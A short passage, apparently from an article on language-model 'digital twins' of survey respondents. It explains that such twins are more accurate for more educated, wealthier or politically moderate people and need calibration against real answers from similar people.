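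The training text also represents some people better than others. Twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. For other people, the model starts from a less suitable population and then adjusts too little to their history. Unlike a hierarchical model, a prompt has no setting for how much people are assumed to differ, so the analyst needs real answers from similar people to measure and correct the error.
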